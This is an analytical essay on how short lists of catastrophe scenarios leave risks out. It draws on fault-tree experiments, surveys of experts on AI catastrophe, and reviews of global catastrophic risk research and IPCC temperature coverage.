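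According to *Support Theory*, the effect is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The mechanics estimated how many of 100 cars had each fault, which is a frequency. Readers of a catastrophe report judge the probability of something that may happen once or never, so the effect may be larger for them than for the mechanics.

Practical experience does not remove the effect. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated probabilities in a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the missing man could have left the search area thought it more likely that he was outside it than those who first considered scenarios in which he was still inside. A search leader who thinks only about places inside the search area may keep his teams there too long.

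### A survey with an "other scenarios" option

The 2021 survey on AI catastrophe by Clarke and colleagues resembles a fault tree with five named branches and one for everything else. The team asked 135 researchers, and 75 replied. The survey records their opinions at that time, and their views were already changing. Sixty-nine per cent said that since they first worked on AI safety or governance, they had become less confident in the "Superintelligence" scenario, the story most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book of that name.

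| Measure | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 to 18 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Median | 10 to 12.5 per cent | 20 per cent |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For each of the six options, the middle half of the answers covered a range 15 to 31 percentage points wide, and the average distance from the mean was 9 to 18 points. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points. More than three-quarters of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less, and at least one respondent gave each named scenario 70 per cent or more.

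The means for the named scenarios are all close to 17 per cent, the share each would get if people divided the probability equally among six options. A bias towards equal shares would produce this pattern, but few respondents can simply have divided by six, since most gave some options very little. Much of the similarity probably comes from averaging strong opinions that differed.

"Other scenarios" received more than any named scenario. This is consistent with the fault-tree experiment, which showed that people give the residual category too little, because a category can be the largest on the list and still be too small. The respondents also had an advantage over the mechanics, because people in their field were actively proposing alternatives to the older stories, which made missing scenarios easier to bring to mind. A bias towards equal shares would have pulled their average down towards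 17 per cent, and poor recall would also have lowered it, so 25 per cent is more likely to be below than above the share they would give this category if they could see every scenario.

Criticisms of the survey's wording point the other way. The team acknowledged that its scenarios were not cleanly separate. Someone who expected a mixture of two scenarios might have entered it under "other", even though both were on the list. The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad, covering any that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The team replied that it had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected to combining the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little.

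A respondent who noticed the broad definition had no obvious category for the 2050 war except "other". A member of the team guessed that most respondents had not thought of such cases, though another comment suggested that at least one had. Some of the 25 per cent may therefore represent missed opportunities to use AI rather than unlisted ways for AI to do harm.

### Using the residual category to measure coverage

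A residual "other" category gives readers an estimate of how much a list of named scenarios omits, which the list alone cannot provide. If respondents give "other" a share r of the probability, they think the named scenarios cover 1 − r of the risk.

With such an estimate, a team can go beyond a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose it has added up its named scenarios and reached 1.7 per cent, and that no scenarios overlap. The total is then

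total risk = 1.7 per cent / (1 − r)

If r is 25 per cent, the total is about 2.3 per cent, but if r should have been 50 per cent, the total is 3.4 per cent. The calculation is only as reliable as the figure for r, which the fault-tree experiments give us most reason to distrust.

A survey team could measure that bias by repeating the fault-tree design, showing half its respondents all five scenarios and the other half only three, chosen at random. Suppose the first half gives 15 per cent to each of the two scenarios hidden from the second half, and 25 per cent to "other". The second half should give "other" 55 per cent. If it gives 40 per cent, respondents have allowed for half of what was missing, much as the mechanics did. The team would have to define the scenarios precisely, or respondents would move cases into the remaining ones and the result would have the ambiguity that Hirt and Castellan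 described.

The test is limited because the two scenarios removed from the list would be well known, so people could remember them, unlike a scenario that nobody has yet described. If people make an allowance of one half for famous omissions, they probably make a smaller one for obscure omissions.

### Twenty-four risks and no "other"

A longer list leaves fewer missing items for readers to think of themselves. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a list with 24 entries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

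The list came from an earlier project that had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. The groups range from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, unemployment and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. This list is far more systematic than the five prominent scenarios of 2021, and other researchers can trace its sources. But it has no category for other risks, so the experts had nowhere to record how much they thought the frameworks had missed.

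For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. That is far below the UN team's threshold of a tenth of the world's population. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching this level if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, they still gave all 24 at least a 5 per cent chance, and five of them more than 10 per cent.

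The length of the list changed what the researchers could conclude. Three of the top five risks are the concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. A team with room for only three scenarios would probably have chosen more dramatic ones. Nobody could then have seen that experts rate these slower harms about as likely to be catastrophic as weapons and cyberattacks. Readers can also compare the risks on one scale, though only coarsely, since the mean severity of the top five ranges from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

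In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of the experts), the concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If every expert named three, these risks received only about 24 per cent of all the choices, and a report limited to them would omit the other three-quarters. The choices measure concern, and the share of the actual risk omitted could be quite different.

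Even a list of 24 risks does not show the overall chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the risks are probably correlated. If each risk had a 5 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 71 per cent. If the catastrophes always happened together, it would be no higher than the largest figure for any single risk, which is about 12 per cent with safeguards in place.

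The entries also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" has the highest chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, at 21.5 per cent. It covers harm from AI systems that are good at deception, cyberattacks or designing weapons, whether through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count there or under "weapons and cyberattacks". A broad category can take in scenarios that would otherwise have gone into "other", which makes the list more complete but the result harder to interpret.

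Support theory suggests that asking about 24 risks separately will produce higher figures than asking one question about AI as a whole. The Delphi figures are higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Most of that gap could have other causes. At least one of the tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Researchers could test how much splitting AI risk into 24 parts raises the figures by asking some of the experts a single question about any AI catastrophe of the same size and comparing the answers.

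### What the experts found missing

The most informative complaint concerned one of the 24 risks on the list, harm to AI systems themselves if they turn out to have interests that people can damage. The rating scale covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and privacy, but none included AI systems. The researchers had told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore caution against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

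A danger can be on a list and still go unassessed, and readers are less likely to notice this than a missing entry. A reader who wonders about the welfare of AI systems finds the entry, sees a low score and stops looking. Apollo Research's pricing similarly hid the distrust in the email assistant story.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The scale did not directly include harm to animals. People may find it easier to imagine a security disaster becoming catastrophic than a gradual social change. Each entry also covers a wide range of cases, such as both government autonomous weapons programmes and a lone attacker using an ordinary AI tool. They chose not to divide the entries further because the experts already had to rate the risks under two scenarios and judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Experts' time therefore limited the detail of the list, as it had limited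 the ratings in the crisis-planning study.

### From car faults to catastrophe reports

The mechanics had seen many cars that would not start, and had usually learned the cause. Readers of catastrophe reports have no comparable experience. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) argues that experts' intuition should be trusted only if they have seen many similar problems, learned the correct answers, and had evidence relevant to those answers. He thinks an engineer who judges a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with earlier trees and the omissions they typically contained. Nobody can learn in this way which routes to extinction a list tends to miss, because no such list has been checked against the event it describes.

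The mechanics also had to write down a number for "all other problems". Readers of a report on three scenarios don't have to do this. They can finish the report without considering what else might happen, so they may allow even less for other possibilities than the mechanics did.

Other differences make readers less likely to overlook what a short list omits. A fault tree looks complete because engineers draw one to cover everything that could go wrong, whereas a title like "three scenarios" makes it clear that the report covers only a selection. Most people also know that the future holds surprises, but they may believe they know every reason a car won't start. Someone already anxious about the future might even overestimate the probability of unnamed dangers.

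The effect therefore probably runs in the same direction for readers of RAND's study or any other, but the mechanics' figure of one-half does not carry over to them. How much the omission matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. Leaving out solar storms makes no difference to someone who asks whether an engineered virus could reach isolated communities, but it may badly mislead someone who asks how worried to be about the century as a whole.

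### Would a caveat correct it?

Authors who study a few scenarios often add a sentence saying that others exist. The fault-tree experiment gives reason to doubt that this is enough. The mechanics had to estimate how many cases belonged to a branch marked "all other problems". That is a stronger reminder than a sentence in an introduction, but it corrected only about half of the error.

How much a caveat helps depends on which explanation is right. If readers assume the authors included everything important, a plain statement that they chose the scenarios for convenience removes the reason to assume so. If readers fail to think of other scenarios, the caveat "this list is not exhaustive" does not suggest any. Strigini observes that errors of omission are hard to find even for engineers looking for them.

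A better caveat would name some of the missing scenarios. A team that studied a war, a pandemic and an eruption could add a page on the five most serious scenarios it left out, with a rough judgement of each and the reason for omitting it. Support theory predicts that readers will respond more to this page than to a general warning, and more still if they have to judge the five scenarios separately. But if the page mentioned only exotic possibilities, readers might decide that everything the report left out was far-fetched.

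Naming omissions can also push estimates too high. Support theory predicts that people judge a category more probable when they split it into more specific possibilities, but it does not identify the list length that produces a correct estimate. A team that wanted to frighten readers could raise their estimates by dividing "other" into thirty entries. The safest course is to show different readers lists of different lengths and publish the results for each, to show how much the estimates depend on the list.

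Qualifications also get lost when people repeat findings, as when press accounts of RAND's three scenarios turned "very hard" into "unlikely". People are likely to repeat a number on a chart more often than the sentence that qualifies it. Saeri and colleagues added a warning about the welfare of AI systems, and also left that risk out of their charts of severity and vulnerability and put its scores in the supplementary material. This prevents readers of the charts from mistaking a confused rating for a low risk, but those who see only the charts have to notice that one of the 24 risks is missing.

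## What accumulates when many studies choose the same scenarios

A reader who distrusts one short list of scenarios can read several. One report may cover a danger that another leaves out, but reading more reports helps much less if different teams make similar choices. To see how similar their choices are, one can treat all research on global catastrophes as one large study and examine how its scenarios were chosen.

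### What 3,437 documents are about

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of this literature. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. Roughly half had too few references in common with the rest to be grouped. In some groups, "existential risk" meant something else, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. After removing these groups and the poorly connected documents, they kept 1,105 for the main review.

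Ten clusters emerged. Four concern sources of danger: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnology. One is about feeding people after a catastrophe. The other five cover the field's basic concepts, governance, risk management, how people reason about risk, and transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster, and there is little on asteroids or the collapse of ecosystems.

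According to the reviewers, asteroids probably get little attention because astronomers have found a large impact unlikely any time soon, and because its effects would resemble those of a huge eruption. They explain the gaps for nuclear war and ecosystems by noting that both subjects have had their own research communities since long before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, and that those communities rarely use the phrase.

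The second explanation is partly a limitation of the search, which finds only people who use certain words. It missed a paper on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, even though Jehn co-wrote it. It also missed most technical research on AI safety, which appears on online forums, so the count probably understates AI's share. The review therefore describes one research community, not everything people know about catastrophes, but that community writes many of the reports that compare catastrophes.

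The community is also small, producing about ten documents in 2010 and just over 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications. Judging by first names, about 75 per cent of the authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. Many of those ten have worked at one of four institutes.

### Eight dangers and 153 crises

*All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) reviewed 31 books and seven reports and found that eight dangers appeared most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets), nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's 2024 assessment for the American government covered all of them except ecological collapse.

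*What could go wrong?* describes a much wider list by Tähtinen and colleagues (2024), who used 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts to name 153 crises that a society could face. The last column of the table puts each of the eight usual dangers in the class that seems to fit it best.

| Class of crisis | Number | Examples | Usual dangers in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 34 | Government overthrow, disinformation, war | Nuclear weapons |
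| Environmental | 32 | Extreme weather, biodiversity loss | Climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, supervolcanoes |
| Technological | 31 | Uncontrolled AI, energy crises | AI, biotechnology |
| Social, cultural and health | 25 | Migrant crises, extreme social stratification | Pandemics |
| Economic | 23 | Banking crises, hyperinflation | None |
| Legal | 8 | Loss of individual liberty | None |

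Eight out of 153 is about 5 per cent, but that makes the usual list look narrower than it is. Most of the 153, such as a lack of broadband, could not kill a tenth of humanity. The empty economic and legal rows are more informative, because a banking crisis kills few people directly but may determine whether a government can afford to respond to a pandemic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed the ways humans might go extinct, is less worried about any single event than about failures of power and food supplies that spread from one system to another.

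The eight also lean towards what Karin Kuhlemann would call dramatic catastrophes rather than slow ones. Six of them can begin with a single event, such as a launch, an outbreak or an impact. Only climate change and ecological collapse are slow by nature. Kuhlemann traces many global catastrophes to overpopulation, which is slower still and absent from the list. Whether or not she is right, slow catastrophes are hard to write as scenarios because they have no obvious first day. Yet experts can rate slow harms highly when a list includes them, as they did in the 2025 Delphi study.

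In *What could go wrong?*, Jehn calls the eight "spot on", based on experience in the field. This is weak confirmation, because anyone who learned the subject from those 38 books and reports would probably agree with them. People recruited in a different way produced a different list, which the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council published. Its ten hazards include algal blooms and connected devices, but not asteroids.

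### Why more studies of the same kind do not correct the error

Meng's identity gives the error of one study's average. If several teams pool their results, each error has two parts. One is chance, which differs from team to team. The other is a lean that all the teams share, for example towards severe scenarios. If b is the shared lean, s the typical chance error of one study and k the number of independent studies, then

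typical error of the pooled average = √(b² + s²/k)

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. The next table uses the same invented list of twenty scenarios, with an average severity of 5. Each team studies three of them, with a shared lean of 1.4 points and a chance error of 1.1.

| Studies pooled | Chance error | Shared lean | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
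| 16 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Pooling a hundred studies makes an analyst more confident without making the estimate much better. The pooled average is about 6.4. An analyst who judged its accuracy from the spread of the results would report a margin of about 0.2, but the actual error is seven times as large.

Choosing the same scenarios also reduces coverage. If twenty teams each drew three of the twenty scenarios at random, together they would study about nineteen. If they all chose from the same eight, the other twelve would remain unstudied no matter how many teams took part.

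When ten teams examine the same engineered virus, they are more likely to find any mistake in the claim that it could reach isolated communities. But judging what most scenarios are like, or how large the total risk is, requires teams whose errors differ. If half of the teams leaned towards severe scenarios and the other half equally towards mild ones, b would be zero.

### How a field comes to repeat its choices

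Researchers mostly study what they already know. Their publications attract grants and students, and the students learn the same subject. A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how far this can go. Two equally dangerous hazards start with one expert each. Every newcomer picks a supervisor at random from the existing experts, regardless of how dangerous the hazards are, and takes up the supervisor's hazard. By the time there are a hundred experts, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one hazard has at least three times as many experts as the other. If the first hazard instead starts with three experts and the second with one, the first keeps three-quarters of the experts on average, however large the field becomes.

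Real researchers have better reasons for their choices than the model's newcomers, but parts of the field's history resemble the model. The cluster of studies on food after catastrophes began in 2015, and Jehn and colleagues trace most of its later work to two publications from that year. One compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce without normal harvests, and the other mapped ways to make the food supply more resilient. A small group of authors has written most of the cluster since then. The topic deserved the attention, but so does ecosystem collapse, and no comparable group has formed around it within the field.

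Many of the field's first scholars were also particularly interested in AI, although Nick Bostrom mentioned it only in passing in the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk". The documents on AI and those on the field's basic concepts still share many references.

Funding reinforces these early choices of scenario. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and more than $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks in general. Not all of the AI grants concerned catastrophes. Grants like these reflect what a funder already believes is dangerous, and they also pay to train the people who will be available for the next study.

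Researchers change subject in response to events. In 2020, the first year of COVID-19, the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same. Because there are so few researchers, more work on one danger can mean less on the others.

### A critique from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the field's leading institutes, criticise both its methods and its membership. They say its best-known texts sort dangers into crude groups, such as natural and man-made, or present "without explanation" a selection of dangers as the ones worth discussing. They also think the field favours speculative dangers because researchers can tell a more complete story about them. Researchers know a good deal about what heat does to crops and bodies, which limits what they can plausibly write about climate change, but in 2021 they had much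 less evidence to limit what they wrote about a future AI.

Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they respond, rather than whether the process could kill everyone. A moderate volcanic eruption matters more under this approach because it could destroy infrastructure the whole world relies on.

Their complaint about unexplained selection is well founded, since even the RAND, Stanford and Apollo teams did not publish the scenarios they rejected. Their complaint about speculation is weaker for AI than it used to be, given the recent cases of malicious AI agents. It may also reverse cause and effect, because many people studying a danger for twenty years will produce a detailed story about it, whether or not that story first attracted them.

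They point out that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires, and that moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They want a more varied field, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy proposals. In support, they cite Hong and Page, who used a mathematical argument and computer models to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group of individually better ones.

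The argument for diversity is the same as the point about b, and it holds only if diversity makes people's errors differ. Researchers from fifty countries who had all read the same three books might still choose the same eight dangers. Neither Cremer and Kemp nor the 2025 review tested whether different people choose different scenarios. There are hints that they do. Boyd and Wilson, who write on policy in New Zealand, have studied which islands could serve as refuges after a nuclear winter, a subject that a researcher in Oxford would be less likely to think of.

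### Nuclear war at the United Nations

In 2020 Boyd and Wilson also searched the UN's digital library for phrases such as "human survival" and for particular dangers. *What could go wrong?* reports that nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of the explicit mentions of existential risk. AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes appeared rarely or not at all.

The academic field writes most about AI and has no cluster on nuclear war, while the UN writes mostly about nuclear war and hardly mentions AI. The danger of nuclear war is the same whoever writes about it, so at least one of these patterns must reflect something other than danger. History is a likely influence, since the UN has had nuclear disarmament bodies for decades and had no comparable bodies for AI. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different search terms and the UN count is several years older. Even so, a reader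 will learn about more dangers by reading both literatures than by reading twice as much of either.

### Too little research on hotter climates?

Researchers usually can't say how much attention a scenario deserves, because nobody knows its probability. Climate change is a partial exception. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used a computer to count the temperatures mentioned in reports published from 2013 to 2019 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate science. They compared the counts with a 2015 estimate of how likely each amount of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million.

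| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3°C | About one-third | Nearly 90% |
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more (included in the row above) | 10% | Less than 1% |

The milder outcomes received more than fifteen times as many mentions per percentage point of probability as the hotter ones. Many of the mentions of high temperatures were not about global warming. One report mentioned 8°C three times, including once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the temperature at which salmon do best.

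*Betting on the best case* met two serious objections when it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible. One reader pointed out that most studies of climate impacts compare a low-emissions pathway with a very high one, which implies 4 to 5°C of warming by 2100. The paper's count misses these studies because they refer to the pathway rather than the temperature. The same reader and another argued that the 2015 probabilities were out of date, because newer estimates gave extreme warming a lower probability. One author accepted that the gap between attention and probability had narrowed but thought it remained. By the paper's figures, the two match only at around 450 parts per million, and the air already contained more than 410.

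*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp, Ilin and colleagues, 2022) then extended the count to every IPCC report up to April 2022. About half the temperature mentions in the first four assessments were above 2°C, compared with only 14 per cent in the sixth. In the comments, an author added that mentions of the highest pathway had risen by about 10 per cent between the fifth and sixth assessments, while mentions of an upper-middle pathway had fallen.

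The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Researchers have studied warming of 1.5°C and 4°C, and have probably neglected the range in between. One of the paper's authors places the gap mainly between 2 and 3.5°C, which covers most of the 2.1 to 3.9°C that the paper gives as the current trajectory for 2100. The critics are therefore probably right that research on impacts has not neglected 4°C, and the authors are right that the reports' emphasis does not match how likely each level of warming is.

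The paper attributes the shift to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments set targets of 1.5 and 2°C. They then asked for a special report on 1.5°C. The experts' background does not seem to be the main cause. Researchers can favor the same scenarios because the same governments request their work, as well as because they have similar training.

### Could the concentration reflect real danger?

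The best defence of the usual list is that its dangers are worse than the rest. Supervolcanoes, for example, deserve more study than broadband failures. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century and considers AI the largest contributor. If he is right, a quarter of the literature may be too small a share for AI. Researchers also have reason to avoid subjects that other people already cover. When large communities were working on nuclear war and few on AI, a newcomer who wanted to be useful might well have chosen AI even if the two were equally dangerous.

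Most estimates of a scenario's severity come from the people who chose to study it. People who think AI is the greatest danger are more likely to specialize in it, and specialists know more ways it could go wrong. A survey of specialists cannot separate the effect of their earlier beliefs from the effect of their knowledge.

Low estimates for neglected dangers are also less reassuring than they look. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, counts a danger as a global catastrophic risk if it has a meaningful chance of exceeding some threshold of severity, and points out that this chance generally grows with uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 10 and two dangers each have an expected severity of 4, with estimates that follow a bell curve. The danger with a standard deviation of 2 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, while the one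 with a standard deviation of 6 has a 16 per cent chance. Baum notes that uncertainty about only the mild outcomes has no such effect. Research tends to reduce uncertainty, so a danger that nobody has studied may deserve more concern than its expected severity alone would justify. But the same reasoning supports studying AI, whose effects are also very uncertain, so it does not settle the dispute in favour of the field's critics.

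An experiment could help settle this. A funder could take a list such as the 153 crises, remove those that plainly could not reach a global scale, and draw ten neglected entries by lot. It would pay teams to study each as thoroughly as others have studied the usual eight, and reviewers who specialise in none of the eighteen would then rate them all. If nearly all of the ten proved mild, the usual list would be justified. If several proved as bad as the eight, expertise and funding would better explain why they had been left out. The draw needs to be random because researchers who choose their own neglected danger will choose one they already believe is serious.

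The timing of research offers an easier test. If researchers choose hazards by how dangerous they are, they should publish more after evidence that a hazard is worse than people thought, and less after evidence that it is milder. If they choose by expertise, publications should follow grants and appointments instead. Asteroids seem to fit the first account, since researchers write little about them now that astronomers consider a large impact unlikely. Volcanoes fit the second better. Smaller eruptions were just as dangerous before anyone studied them, but researchers concentrated on supervolcanoes until 2021, when Mani and colleagues examined smaller eruptions and found that they could have catastrophic effects too.
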